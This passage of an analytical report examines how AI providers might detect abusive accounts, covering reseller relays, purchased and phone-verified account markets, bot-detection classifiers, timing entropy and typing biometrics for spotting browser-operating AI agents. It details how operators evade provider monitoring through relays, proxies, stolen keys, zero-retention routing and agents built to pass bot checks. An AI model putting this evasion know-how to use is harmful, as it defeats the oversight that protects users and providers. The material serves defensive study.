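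The account with more than a dozen customers, which Anthropic described in September 2026, used a newly created, randomly generated email address. It connected through servers in the United States that hid its origin, and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Anthropic traced the operator's logins to proxies that a banned account farm had also used. One customer completed a project in about an hour. A reviewer who treated the account as a single user would have seen that project alongside the other customers' unrelated work.

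This makes it hard to judge a relay's customers. A serious finding about one customer is not evidence against the others, who may only have wanted a discount or may live in a country where the provider does not sell its model. The provider can only ban the account, which cuts off every customer until they find another reseller. Relays also recover quickly. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind another such service in May 2026, its operator regained access within days and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new names. Some relays also send requests through customers of the provider that have zero data retention, so the provider has no stored content to review.

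GTG-15001, the dating-app studio, relied on Chinese resellers to obtain and rotate its access to AI models. Anthropic closed a group of throwaway organisations registered under false names, as well as accounts that the studio's employees held in their own names.

Sometimes the people writing the requests do not know about the relay. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded some Kimi users' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Moonshot sent these requests through its 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. One user, an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, pasted in internal code and working credentials from several firms. Anthropic says DeepSeek did something similar with selected users who reached its models through programming tools. For these requests, the account holder's name was false and the user had not chosen to use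 Claude.

Relays can make money from their customers' data as well as from the fees they charge. Some save customers' exchanges with the models and sell them to AI labs. Anthropic believes MiniMax set up a relay through a shell company for this purpose, because the service offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from MiniMax or any other Chinese developer.

The supply routes feed into one another. Criminals sell stolen keys to brokers, who supply resellers, who use each key until its allowance runs out. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' real Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers. A stranger's requests could therefore appear to come from a person who had signed up for a discount.

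### What fraud researchers learned about the market

Researchers studied the trade in accounts long before there was demand for access to language models, generally by buying from the sellers. For *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues paid eight services to solve CAPTCHAs. Every five minutes for about five months, they sent one puzzle to all eight services at once. The puzzles came from 25 popular websites and from reCaptcha, which supplied puzzles to many other sites.

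The services charged between $1 and $20 per thousand puzzles. Seven of the eight gave correct answers 86 to 89 percent of the time, and the median response took 14 seconds. Human workers solved the puzzles for as little as $0.50 per thousand. Advertised wages were as high as $10 per thousand in 2007, but fell as the services recruited in countries with lower pay.

In one small hybrid operation, a program created Gmail accounts in bulk by filling in the registration forms. When Google showed it a CAPTCHA, the program sent the image to a solving service, which charged a fifth of a cent and paid a worker half of that to type the answer. The program then continued the registration.

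Motoyama and colleagues calculated when software would become cheaper than human workers. A solver that cost $10,000 to develop would have to solve about 20 million puzzles to match labour at $0.50 per thousand, and websites could change their puzzles long before then. Image recognition has improved greatly since 2010, so the result may well be different now. Still, the labour market survived for some time. The security company F5 had someone work for a solving service and reported in *How cybercriminals bypass CAPTCHA* that the job paid about $0.0004 per puzzle, or $1.92 for an eight-hour day.

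For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 Twitter accounts, with Twitter's permission, by placing regular orders with 27 merchants over ten months. The median price was $0.04 per account. Merchants filled 70 percent of the orders within a day, often from stock. The median account was 31 days old when sold, and one merchant's accounts were almost a year old. Age was a selling point because websites hesitated to close older accounts on weak evidence.

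The merchants had registered 79 percent of the accounts from different network addresses, spread over 164 countries, so blocking addresses would not have stopped them. Extra checks raised prices without ending the trade. Twitter accounts cost an average of $47 per thousand with a confirmed email address and $30 without. Facebook accounts cost about $0.10 each, or $0.45 to $1.50 if verified by phone. When Twitter required a CAPTCHA, 92 percent of the merchants' attempts failed. Thomas and colleagues could not explain this failure rate, given how accurate the paid solvers were. The merchants still registered thousands of accounts by trying again.

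For a provider, the study's most useful finding is that the effect of a mass ban weakened within two weeks. The researchers used patterns in the names and sign-up process to identify several million accounts from these merchants, and Twitter suspended 95 percent of the merchants' fraudulent accounts. The researchers immediately ordered 14,067 more and found that Twitter had already suspended 90 percent of them. Two weeks later, the share in a new batch of 6,879 was down to 54 percent, and prices had not risen appreciably. The ban removed most of the merchants' existing accounts but did not stop them from producing more, much as Alibaba lost one pool and carried on with another.

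### What it costs to replace 1,000 accounts

Phone checks are the most expensive of these barriers. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) announced a public index that tracks the daily price of passing a text-message check on over 500 websites and apps. Vendors sell this verification using large banks of SIM cards or virtual phone numbers. The researchers took prices and stock levels from the listings of four vendors at a time, out of the ten with the most traffic.

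From July 2024 to July 2025, verifying an account cost an average of $0.26 with a US phone number, $0.10 with a British one and $0.08 with a Russian one. The average was $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo identification. When the researchers tested the service, verifying fake US Facebook accounts worked 21 percent of the time with one large vendor and over 90 percent with another. Much of the difference came from the type of number, because websites can now recognise many virtual numbers.

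These figures allow a rough estimate of what an operator pays to replace *N* banned accounts. Let *v* be the price of a phone verification, *e* the price of an email address, *c* the price of a CAPTCHA solution and *a* the share of solutions that are correct. Let *s* be the chance that the phone verification succeeds. If the operator pays for every attempt, successful or not, the total is

*N* × (*v* + *e* + *c* / *a*) / *s*.

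Thomas and colleagues found that an email address cost about $0.006. The example below also assumes that a CAPTCHA solution costs $0.002 and that 87 percent of solutions are correct, in line with what Motoyama and colleagues found.

| Phone number | Chance of success | Cost of 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| British | 90 percent | $120 |
| US | 90 percent | $298 |
| US | 21 percent | $1,278 |
| Japanese | 90 percent | $5,487 |

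With a US number and a 90 percent success rate, the operator needs about 1,111 attempts. Phone verification makes up 97 percent of the cost, so errors in the old email and CAPTCHA prices barely change the total. The success rates affect it much more, but they come from a test of Facebook, and an AI provider may be better or worse at spotting bad numbers. A vendor whose numbers work 90 percent of the time also probably charges more than the average.

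The estimate leaves out payment cards, home internet connections and the operator's time. If the accounts pay for heavy use of a model, that bill could easily exceed everything in the table. Even so, $298 is little to an operation like Date Bait, whose staff appeared to be making thousands of dollars a day and which needed far fewer than 1,000 accounts. The Jerusalem Post quoted Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the Cambridge research, as calling the costs of phone verification "absolutely trivial".

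A provider could make accounts more expensive to obtain by refusing virtual phone numbers or numbers from the countries where they are cheapest, but refusing numbers by country would also shut out honest customers who live there. Neither measure would affect an operator who steals an API key, because the key's owner has already passed the checks. Customers who buy access through a relay would notice these measures only if the reseller raised its prices, and a reseller that uses stolen keys would have no reason to do so.

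## Why sorting accounts into bots and humans fails

Sign-up checks stop few determined operators, so a provider also has to find abusive accounts that are already open. Researchers studying Twitter took on a similar task much earlier, and for years they examined accounts one at a time and tried to decide whether a person or a program ran each one. This worked well for simple bots, but it worked worst for accounts that people and software shared.

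### Humans, bots and cyborgs

For their 2010 study of cyborgs, Chu and colleagues collected 512,407 Twitter accounts and labelled 6,000 of them by hand, 2,000 each as human, bot and cyborg. They labelled an account human if its posts were original and specific, such as a complaint that the Yankees had lost again. Signs of a bot included copied posts, automatic news items, spam links and following large numbers of people in a short time. They labelled an account a cyborg if it showed evidence of both a person and a program. They discarded accounts that were too hard to classify.

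Their classifier measured how regular an account's posting times were, whether its text resembled known spam, and several account properties. Links and posting tools were especially useful for telling bots from humans. On average, 97 percent of a bot's posts contained links, compared with 29 percent of a human's. About 87 percent of bots' posts came through Twitter's API or other automatic tools, while about 70 percent of humans' posts came from the website or a phone.

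Two years later, Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues (*Detecting Automation of Twitter Accounts*, 2012) switched to a random forest, which takes a majority vote among many decision trees. The table shows the share of each class that the two versions classified correctly.

| True class | 2010 version | 2012 version |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 94.9 percent | 98.6 percent |
| Bot | 93.7 percent | 97.7 percent |
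| Cyborg | 82.8 percent | 91.6 percent |

In the 2010 test, the classifier made 286 errors on 3,000 accounts, all involving cyborgs. It classified 172 cyborgs as humans or bots, and 114 humans and bots as cyborgs. Some cyborgs looked human because their owners occasionally replied to followers by hand, which made the timing less regular. Better data would not settle whether to count cyborgs as bots or humans, because that depends on policy. Chu and colleagues pointed out that a strict policy could count every cyborg as a bot, while a loose one could count it as a human.

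When the researchers ran both versions on all 512,407 accounts, each classified more than a third as cyborgs. The estimated share of bots fell from 13.8 percent in the first version to 10.5 percent in the second, a difference of about 17,000 accounts.

The accuracy figures are probably too high for ordinary use, partly because the researchers dropped the hard cases. Another reason is that the classifier used the same features that people had looked at when labelling the accounts, namely links, posting tools and follower counts. Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, warn that this overlap gives a detector an unfair advantage in tests.

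### How BotOrNot scores an account

Social scientists mostly relied on a public tool called BotOrNot, later renamed Botometer, which scores any Twitter account from 0 (probably human) to 1 (probably a bot). According to *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017), the tool downloads up to 200 of the account's recent posts and up to 100 posts that mention it. It then calculates 1,150 features covering the account's profile, the users it interacts with, the network of retweets and mentions around it, and the timing, language and emotional tone of its posts.

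A random forest compares these features with those of known accounts. The first training set had about 15,000 bots caught with honeypots (decoy accounts that attract bots) and 16,000 human accounts. The researchers measured performance with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen human. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The tool reached an AUC of 0.95 on accounts from the same collection as its training data, but only 0.85 on a newer collection that the researchers and four volunteers labelled by hand. It typically gave the older bots scores of around 0.9 and the newer ones around 0.6. Adding the new accounts to the training data raised the AUC to 0.94, but people first had to find and label examples of the newer bots.

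The labels were uncertain. Two people labeling the same account agreed 75 percent of the time on average. Varol and colleagues used their detector to estimate that 9 to 15 percent of active English-language Twitter accounts were bots. Rodič's review gives the same range for social media in general, which this evidence can't support.

### Bots with human writers

Grimme and colleagues gave BotOrNot a harder test with the 30 Twitter bots they ran for *Social Bots*. The bots' software published posts written by people. It also kept to a daily rhythm, with breaks to imitate sleep, and followed other users to get them to follow back. The researchers then compared the bots' scores with those of ordinary German accounts.

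| Feature group | What shaped it | Difference from ordinary German accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone, length and variety of posts | Human writers | None detected |
| Grammar and types of words | Human writers | Clear |
| Friends, network and timing | Software that imitated people | None detected |
| Profile and account history | The accounts were new | Clear |

The human writers therefore helped the bots pass as human in tone and content. The grammar of the posts stood out, possibly because they used a lot of slang to promote a hashtag. The experiment had no comparison group of bots with machine-written posts, so it does not show how much the writers improved the scores.

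The 27 bots that stayed active scored between 0.37 and 0.60, with an average of 0.48. As a group, they scored significantly higher than ordinary accounts, but no single score was high enough to identify a bot. Individual scores vary a lot, but averaging 27 of them removes much of that variation. Grimme and colleagues could take this average only because they already knew which accounts belonged together.

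### False positives and unstable scores

When scores fall near the middle, the tool's users have to choose a cut-off. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The false positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, note that Pew Research Center counted accounts as bots above 0.43, while another study used 0.76. The lower cut-off would catch 19 of Grimme's 27 bots, and the higher one would catch none. The tool changed between these studies, so the comparison only illustrates how much the result can depend on the researcher's choice of cut-off.

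Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested Botometer on 4,134 accounts that they considered clearly human or clearly automated. Many belonged to members of the US Congress or the German parliament, and many others were self-declared bots. The set also included accounts from Varol's collection. To imitate Twitter as a whole, they resampled the accounts so that 15 percent were bots.

With a cut-off of 0.76, precision was 59 percent and recall was 20 percent. Among 100,000 accounts, the tool would catch about 3,000 of the 15,000 bots and wrongly flag about 2,100 of the 85,000 humans. The false positive rate would be only about 2.5 percent, but 41 percent of the flagged accounts would belong to humans. When the human accounts were those of German politicians, precision fell to 24 percent and recall to 10 percent.

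The scores also changed from day to day. Over three months, 27 percent of the self-described bots scored above 0.76 on some days and below it on others. So did 7 percent of the German politicians and fewer than 1 percent of the American ones. A platform that enforced this cut-off automatically could close an account that it would have left open the day before.

Botometer's developers replied that some of the German politicians might have automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser examined the 27 politicians who scored above the cut-off and found one possible case, a politician whose Facebook posts also appeared automatically on Twitter. Most of the others had barely used their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested version 3 of the tool and acknowledge that version 4 performed better overall.

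Cresci and colleagues, including Filippo Menczer, who helped build BotOrNot, defend bot research against some of its critics. They argue that some apparent false positives come from mismatched definitions. Many detectors count any partly automated account as a bot, so an evaluator who labels cyborgs as human will make those detectors look worse than they are. This point about measurement is fair, but it does not help someone decide whether to close an account, because automation alone does not prove misuse. Cresci and colleagues also consider bot detection far from solved and say no single detector can find every type of bot.

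### When fluent text stopped being evidence

Chu and colleagues treated an original and specific post as evidence of a human author. A reply about the iPad's large touch screen seemed human, while "I like it" could have come from a person or a bot. Language models have since made it easy to automate posts that sound specific and original.

An early example, now mainly of historical interest, is "fox8", a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that promoted cryptocurrency websites and apparently used ChatGPT to write posts. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) describe finding it by searching Twitter for "as an AI language model", a phrase ChatGPT used when it refused a request and which the network's operators had carelessly left in posts. The search found 9,112 accounts that had posted the phrase. In a sample of 100, about three quarters probably belonged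 to people sharing ChatGPT's output. Some of the rest kept linking to the same three suspicious websites, which led the researchers to the network.

Programs for detecting machine-written text could not reliably distinguish the fox8 accounts from human ones. The relationships between the accounts were much more revealing. On average, each account followed about 13 others in the network, and any two were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts from the rest of the search results. Most of the accounts were more than seven years old, which would have made them look more genuine. The search could find only operators who had failed to check their posts, so fox8 may not resemble more careful networks.

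Models now write fluently and many people use them, so neither fluency nor signs of machine writing are good evidence of whether a person or a bot runs an account. If the people who label accounts can no longer rely on the posts, a detector trained on their labels will repeat their mistakes.

*TRACE-Bot* (2026) attributes the falling accuracy of existing detectors to their reliance on language or isolated pieces of content, and proposes a detector that combines text with behaviour. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (Katyal, 2026) suggests relying mainly on an account's history. In a set of 2,432 Twitter accounts, features such as account age, follower counts and profile details gave an AUC of 0.977, compared with 0.830 for text features. When Katyal altered the bots' posts to look more human, the text classifier's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785, while the history classifier's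 performance barely changed.

This is weaker support for account history than it seems. Katyal rewrote the posts with simple rules that removed surplus links, hashtags and capital letters, not with a language model. These changes could not have affected the history features, which ignore the text. The accounts also appear to predate modern language models. Humans in the sample were unusually easy to recognise because 46 percent of them had Twitter's verified badge, compared with 1.8 percent of all the accounts that Chu and colleagues collected in 2009. Katyal acknowledges that stolen accounts and patiently aged ones would defeat the method.

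Using language models as detectors has not clearly helped either. La Gatta et al. (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, tested Llama and Mistral models on three standard collections of Twitter accounts. On the one from 2020, their language-model detector had a recall of 62 percent and a precision of 73 percent. BotBuster, a detector trained for the task, performed better on all three. Current language models are much more capable than the ones tested and might do better.

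### How platforms changed what they enforce

Before language models became common, platforms had begun to focus less on whether accounts were automated. Grimme and colleagues noticed that a 2017 Facebook paper on "false amplification" never used the term "social bot". According to Cresci and colleagues, security and integrity experts at major platforms also doubted the accuracy and usefulness of bot detection, and some researchers wanted to shift effort towards finding coordinated harmful behaviour.

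The best-known result is Facebook's rule against coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which its parent company Meta also applies to Instagram. The rule covers groups of accounts that work together to mislead people about who is behind them, typically with fake accounts at the centre. It applies whether a script or a paid employee posts the messages. Meta's later threat reports therefore describe networks, listing how many accounts and pages the company removed from each and, where it can tell, who ran them.

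This rule solves several problems that made the classifiers fail. It prohibits a troll farm whose staff type every post, even though a perfect bot detector would call each of its accounts human, and it allows a broadcaster to schedule its news posts. The company also no longer has to distinguish cyborgs from bots.

The rule did not cover the teenagers' Tulsa rally prank, and it probably would not cover the campaign apps described by Kunst and colleagues, because neither relies on fake accounts. An investigator must also show that the accounts belong together, which takes more evidence than a score for one account. Methods that compare groups of accounts still need cut-offs. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser consider these methods promising but warn against choosing the cut-offs arbitrarily.

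### Why per-account classifiers are still useful

A platform still has reasons to score individual accounts. A classifier needs data about only one account at a time, so running it on every account takes little computation. Comparing every pair among a million accounts would take about 500 billion comparisons, although practical methods avoid most of them. A classifier can also flag the first account an operator opens, before there is a group to find.

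Simple bots are common enough that removing them automatically is worthwhile, because it leaves investigators more time for difficult cases. The bots in BotOrNot's original training data were easy to recognise, and Chu's classifier almost never mistook a plain bot for a person.

Classifiers also make abuse more expensive. Chu and colleagues noted that a bot could imitate human timing only by posting much less often, so its operator would need more accounts to send the same number of messages. When accounts cost a few cents each, the added expense is small for a well-funded group but may discourage a petty spammer. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser criticize Botometer but think it can still be useful as one step when people investigate individual accounts.

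### What carries over to model providers

Even a perfect bot detector would not have exposed Date Bait, because it would have correctly classified the staff as people and the chatbot as automated.

Some features used to detect bots on Twitter, such as followers and retweets, have no equivalent at a model provider, and others mean something different. Posting through the API was a useful sign of a bot on Twitter, but a model provider sells API access so that customers can automate their work. A detector that treated automation as suspicious would flag many ordinary businesses. Automation is more informative in the chat product, where a person normally types. Heavy scripted use of a consumer subscription might point to a reseller relay, but it would not show what the relay's customers were doing.

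Recognising machine-written text also helps a provider little, because it already knows that its model wrote the replies. A provider's advantage over outside researchers is that it may have the requests. Yang and Menczer could see only the refusals that fox8's operators had posted by accident. If the operators used ChatGPT, as seems likely, OpenAI could have seen which accounts received those refusals and, if it had stored the content, what those accounts had asked for.

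Account history, a signal used in bot detection, also helps detect misuse of AI models, but it has the same weaknesses. A new account with a false name may deserve a closer look, but a provider that trusted old accounts too much would miss attackers using keys stolen from those accounts.

*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that standard tests exaggerate detectors' performance because they compare bots with randomly chosen users. It recommends comparing bots with harmless accounts that post as often but show no coordination, and testing detectors on later data and other platforms. Model providers could apply this advice almost directly, using accounts from translation agencies, customer-service chatbots and legitimate companion apps as the harmless group. A detector that separated GTG-15001's dating personas from random customers might only have learned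 to recognise heavy use. It would have to separate them from a legitimate companion app with similar traffic before anyone could trust it to find fraud.

Providers can also use the idea of coordinated deception, but they need to adapt it. Many accounts under common control may belong to a company's employees, so the provider has to look for deception as well, such as invented names or a concealed location. Meta's rule also assumes that a few people are hiding behind many accounts, but a reseller relay can hide many unrelated people behind one account.

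## Signals in timing and sessions

A provider knows when each request arrived even if the customer has zero data retention, so it can often analyze timing without access to the content. Request times can help show whether a person or a script is using an account, and sometimes whether a group of people keeps office hours. They are much weaker evidence of whether the work is abusive.

### Gaps between requests

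The basic measurement is the gap in time between one request and the next. A script on a fixed timer produces gaps of nearly the same length. A person might send a follow-up after twenty seconds, read the reply for five minutes and then go to lunch. An account's gap distribution shows how often each length occurs.

Gianvecchio, Xie and colleagues studied 1,440 hours of 2007 Yahoo! chat room logs in *Humans and Bots in Internet Chat* (2011). People mostly left short gaps between messages, but a few gaps were extremely long. Bots with fixed timers had gaps clustered around a few values, such as 40, 105 and 160 seconds. Other bots used random delays, for example between 45 and 125 seconds, but their range was still much narrower than a person's.

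### Entropy as a measure of irregularity

Entropy measures how unpredictable a value is. To calculate it for gaps, an analyst sorts them into ranges, called bins, and finds the share *P*(*x*) of gaps in each bin *x*. The entropy in bits is

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *P*(*x*) log₂ *P*(*x*).

If all the gaps are in one bin, the entropy is 0. If they are spread evenly over four bins, it is 2 bits.

This formula ignores the order of the gaps. A script that alternates between waiting 10 and 50 seconds has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a coin toss, although anyone who had seen a few of its gaps could predict the next. Conditional entropy takes order into account by measuring how uncertain the next gap is when the previous ones are known:

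*H*(*Xₘ* | *X₁*, …, *Xₘ₋₁*) = *H*(*X₁*, …, *Xₘ*) − *H*(*X₁*, …, *Xₘ₋₁*).

Here *m* is the length of the pattern, including the next gap. For the alternating script, both terms on the right are 1 bit when *m* is 2, so the conditional entropy is 0.

Longer patterns can reveal subtler regularities, but they need more data. With five bins, there are 625 possible patterns of four gaps, so a record of 100 gaps will contain many patterns only once. If a pattern of three gaps occurs only once, the record shows only one gap following it, so that gap looks certain. Conditional entropy then falls towards 0 even if the gaps are random.

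Gianvecchio and Wang, in *An Entropy-Based Approach to Detecting Covert Timing Channels*, faced this problem when looking for hidden messages in the delays between network packets. One device they discuss leaks what someone types by slightly delaying the keypresses. They used a corrected conditional entropy, which researchers had previously applied to heart and brain recordings:

CCE(*Xₘ* | *X₁*, …, *Xₘ₋₁*) = CE(*Xₘ* | *X₁*, …, *Xₘ₋₁*) + perc(*Xₘ*) × EN(*X₁*).

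CE and EN are the conditional and ordinary entropy estimated from the data, and perc is the share of patterns of length *m* that occur only once. If every pattern is unique, CE is 0 and perc is 1, so the corrected entropy equals EN rather than a misleading 0. Gianvecchio and Wang calculated the corrected entropy for several values of *m* and used the lowest result.

Gianvecchio and colleagues tested both measures on chat bots, using samples of 100 messages. They set the cut-offs so that about 1 percent of people would be wrongly flagged. The table shows the share of bots that each measure detected from gaps alone.

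| What made the bot post | Entropy | Corrected conditional entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed timer | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| A random timer | 100 percent | 72 percent in August, 100 percent in November |
| Keywords in other people's messages | 3 percent | 13 percent |
| Keywords, with more than 11,000 rules | 0 percent | 4 percent |

The keyword bots were hard to detect because they replied to people, so their timing was irregular too. A timing test would have the same problem with GTG-15001's dating personas, which also replied to real users and would have roughly matched the rhythm of each user's messages.

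Message length was a better signal for detecting the keyword bots. Corrected conditional entropy, applied to message lengths, detected all of the simpler bots and 91 percent of the advanced ones. But those bots filled in templates, and language models vary their replies much more, so this result may no longer hold.

### A script and a person on one account

Timing statistics can also fail when an account combines two simple patterns. Suppose a script sends one request at the start of every minute, or 1,440 a day. A person on the same account sends 60 messages between 09:00 and 18:00, always more than a minute apart, and takes an hour off for lunch.

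To calculate entropy, we can sort the gaps into six bins: under 1 minute, 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8, 8 to 16, and 16 minutes or more. In this example, the person's gaps are spread almost evenly over the last five.

| Requests included | Number | Median gap | Longest gap | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script only | 1,440 | 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 0 bits |
| Person only | 60 | About 6 minutes | 1 hour | 2.32 bits |
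| Both together | 1,500 | 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 0.40 bits |

Each of the person's messages splits one of the script's gaps in two, so the combined record has 1,379 gaps of 60 seconds and 120 shorter ones. The lunch break isn't visible because the script kept sending requests during it. A script running alone that retried 60 failed requests could produce the same combined figures. The number of requests per hour would be a small clue, since it would rise from 60 at night to about 67 during the day.

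Gianvecchio and Wang also caution that such estimates assume a process whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time. An account that a person uses only during the day breaks that assumption.

A provider can solve this by separating the requests before calculating anything. It can split them by interface (chat product or API), by client (the program or API key that sent them), or by session (one conversation or one run of activity without a long pause). If the person uses the chat product and the script uses the API, splitting by interface recovers the first two rows of the table exactly.

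If the script and the person use the same API key, the provider may still be able to separate them by time. The script's requests all arrive in the same second of the minute, while the person's are spread over all 60 seconds. Filtering out that second would remove all of the script's requests and, on average, only one of the person's messages. In practice, network delays would make the separation less accurate. The provider would also need almost two days of the person's messages to reach the 100 that Gianvecchio and colleagues used.

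*Statistical Modelling of Computer Network Traffic Event Times* (2017) analysed login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Some types of event recurred so regularly that they were probably automatic, so to study people, the researchers kept only the types that suggested someone was at the computer.

Splitting timing data by conversation is particularly useful when many people share an account. *ServeGen* (2025), a study of commercial traffic to language models, found that requests to a reasoning model arrived roughly independently of one another. It measured the waits between turns of the same conversation separately. A reseller relay with many customers could show the same overall pattern, while the pauses within its individual conversations were still recognisably human.

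### Office hours and lunch breaks

People who work together often start work, eat and go home at the same time. The best-known evidence that abusive operations do this comes from a Google study, *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (Bursztein, Benko and colleagues, 2014). It examined criminals who broke into accounts by hand, searched them for anything valuable and often asked the owners' contacts for money. Such break-ins were rare, at about nine per million active users per day.

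The study drew on 14 datasets from 2011 to 2014, including 575 hijacked accounts and two weeks of login attempts, covering 300 of the hijackers' network addresses each day. The researchers also entered 200 fake passwords into phishing pages and recorded when someone tried to use them. Hijackers tried 20 percent of them within half an hour and 50 percent within seven hours. Once inside a real account, hijackers spent an average of three minutes deciding whether it was worth exploiting, and another 15 to 20 minutes exploiting it if it was. They tried only about ten accounts from each network address, which made their logins hard to distinguish from ordinary traffic.

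Google also reviewed the activity of five individual hijackers over a short period. They started at around the same time each day, took the same one-hour lunch break and were mostly inactive at weekends. They followed the same schedule for processing new password lists and for dividing their time between current scams and new victims. They worked on different victims from different network addresses, but used the same tools and some of the same phone numbers.

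Bursztein and colleagues called this "circumstantial evidence" that hijackers may work in organised groups. It shows how only five people worked, and Google already knew they were hijackers, so it does not show how accurately a provider could find other hijackers by looking for lunch breaks.

Office hours are weak evidence that an account belongs to a staffed operation, because many ordinary customers keep them too. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of commercial access to openly available models, found that requests were lowest between 6 and 8 a.m. and peaked between 3 and 4 p.m., with the busiest periods on weekdays. Suppose 90 percent of accounts in staffed operations and 50 percent of legitimate accounts keep office hours, and 1 account in 1,000 belongs to such an operation. An account that keeps office hours then has only about a 1.8 in 1,000 chance of belonging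 to one. A lunch break shared by several supposedly unrelated accounts is more informative, but it is evidence about the accounts as a group.

Operations can also run in shifts, like the scam centre where Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil worked. If two shifts share an account, it might go quiet briefly at the same time every evening, then resume on another device in a different writing style. Hotel receptionists who share an account could produce the same pattern.

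Some staffed operations don't keep a recognisable working day. OpenAI traced parts of Trolling Stone, a campaign about an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, to Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay. If people in all three countries worked from 09:00 to 18:00 local time, the campaign would be active for 17 hours a day. A provider would need to separate the accounts to see anyone's working hours.

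### When working hours contradict a location

Working hours can be more useful for checking an account holder's claimed location. OpenAI used them this way in a case it named Silver Lining Playbook. The users wrote as employees of "Nimbus Hub Consulting", the supposed Hong Kong consulting firm, and invited US state officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. One account drafted an email from a supposed representative of a Shanghai public relations organisation.

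The users' mainland business hours could contradict a VPN address in America or Europe, but could not show that the users were on the mainland rather than in Hong Kong, because the two share a time zone. The simplified characters in the prompts were better evidence that they were on the mainland, but not conclusive, since many people who live in Hong Kong grew up on the mainland. The days the users worked around public holidays might have helped show which place they were in, because mainland China often makes up for long holidays with working weekends and Hong Kong does not.

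The false company identity, the VPNs, the hours and the characters together made a much stronger case than any one of them alone. OpenAI still could not tell whether the users had sent the emails, and it found no evidence that any recipient had replied.

### Typing and pointer movements

In a web chat, the provider can also measure what happens before the user sends a request. Code in the page can record how long the user holds each key, the time between keystrokes, pointer movements, and scrolling. Websites have long used these measurements, called behavioural biometrics, to detect bots and fraud. Recent research has tested whether they can also detect AI agents that operate a web browser.

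For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website where seven AI agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. Each agent completed 1,000 trials. A classifier that used typing, scrolling and pointer behaviour had an F1 score of 0.9994, while one that used browser and device settings scored 0.82. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Cloudflare's commercial bot detection blocked only one of the seven agents.

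Three of the agents pasted text instead of typing it. Three others averaged 1 to 10 milliseconds between keys, far faster than any person can type. The students' timing varied much more, and they often pressed one key before releasing the previous one.

The classifier was tested on the same agents and tasks it was trained on, so it might do worse with new ones. An agent's behavior may also change between versions. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) found that an agent called Skyvern filled in text without keystrokes, whereas the version that Wang and colleagues tested typed the last 20 characters of longer entries.

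A detector designed to separate people from bots may not classify AI agents reliably. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained four detectors on people and simulated bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a browser. Three classified 30 to 39 percent of the sessions as human. The fourth detected every session but relied on incidental differences such as missing scroll events. When the researchers added "agent" as a third category, their detectors missed no agent sessions.

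The detectors still classified between 0.7 and 1.5 percent of human sessions as bots. On a service with a million human sessions a day, that would be 7,000 to 15,000 false alarms a day. The rates could be higher in practice, because the human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, which is a much narrower activity than using a chatbot.

Choudhary and colleagues found that the rate of pointer movements and the variation in click length were enough to detect agents, because the software controlling the browser did not produce the stream of small movements that a physical mouse does. They had expected timing to distinguish agents, since an agent pauses while the model decides what to do and then acts in a burst, but the detectors worked without the features designed to measure this.

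That advantage may not last. In *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) built an agent that passed every existing bot check they tried. They identified the timing between actions as a signal defenders can still use.

None of these measurements is available for an API, because the customer's server sends the provider a finished request with no record of whether someone typed it, pasted it or generated it with a script. In a web chat, the measurements can make innocent users look suspicious, such as people who dictate messages or use assistive software. Collecting them also raises privacy concerns, because typing rhythm may help identify a person.

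### Innocent explanations

Each timing signal has ordinary causes that a provider should consider before treating it as evidence of abuse.

| Signal | Possible abuse | Innocent cause | What could help to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests at fixed intervals | A script running a scam | A scheduled job, such as an hourly sales report | Whether the job fits the customer's business |
| Activity all night | Scam staff working in shifts | A night worker | Whether the account is quiet during the day |
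| A sudden change of country | A sold or stolen account | A traveller | Whether the active hours move with the network address |
| Several rhythms on one account | A reseller relay or stolen key | A shared team account | Whether the users work on related projects |
| No keystrokes in the chat product | A script operating the browser | Pasting or dictation | Whether the same user types at other times |

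These checks can flag legitimate users. A traveller may keep to office hours in their home time zone, and someone who uses a VPN for privacy will appear to change country without changing their routine. Heavy use is not conclusive either. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) suggests that high-volume users who call many different models may be automated applications, proxies, model routers or agents, so a lawful routing service could look much like a reseller relay.

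Coding agents are especially hard to judge by timing. A developer may give one a task in the evening and leave it running for hours. The agent sends its next request when a test or file search finishes, so the gaps between requests can be irregular even though nobody is present. In the Chinese espionage campaign, Claude worked for hours between the operator's brief reviews. A programmer who checks an agent's changes after it rewrites some software could produce the same rhythm. To tell the operator from the programmer, a provider would need to know what each had asked the agent to do.

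## Signals in the content and organisation of the work

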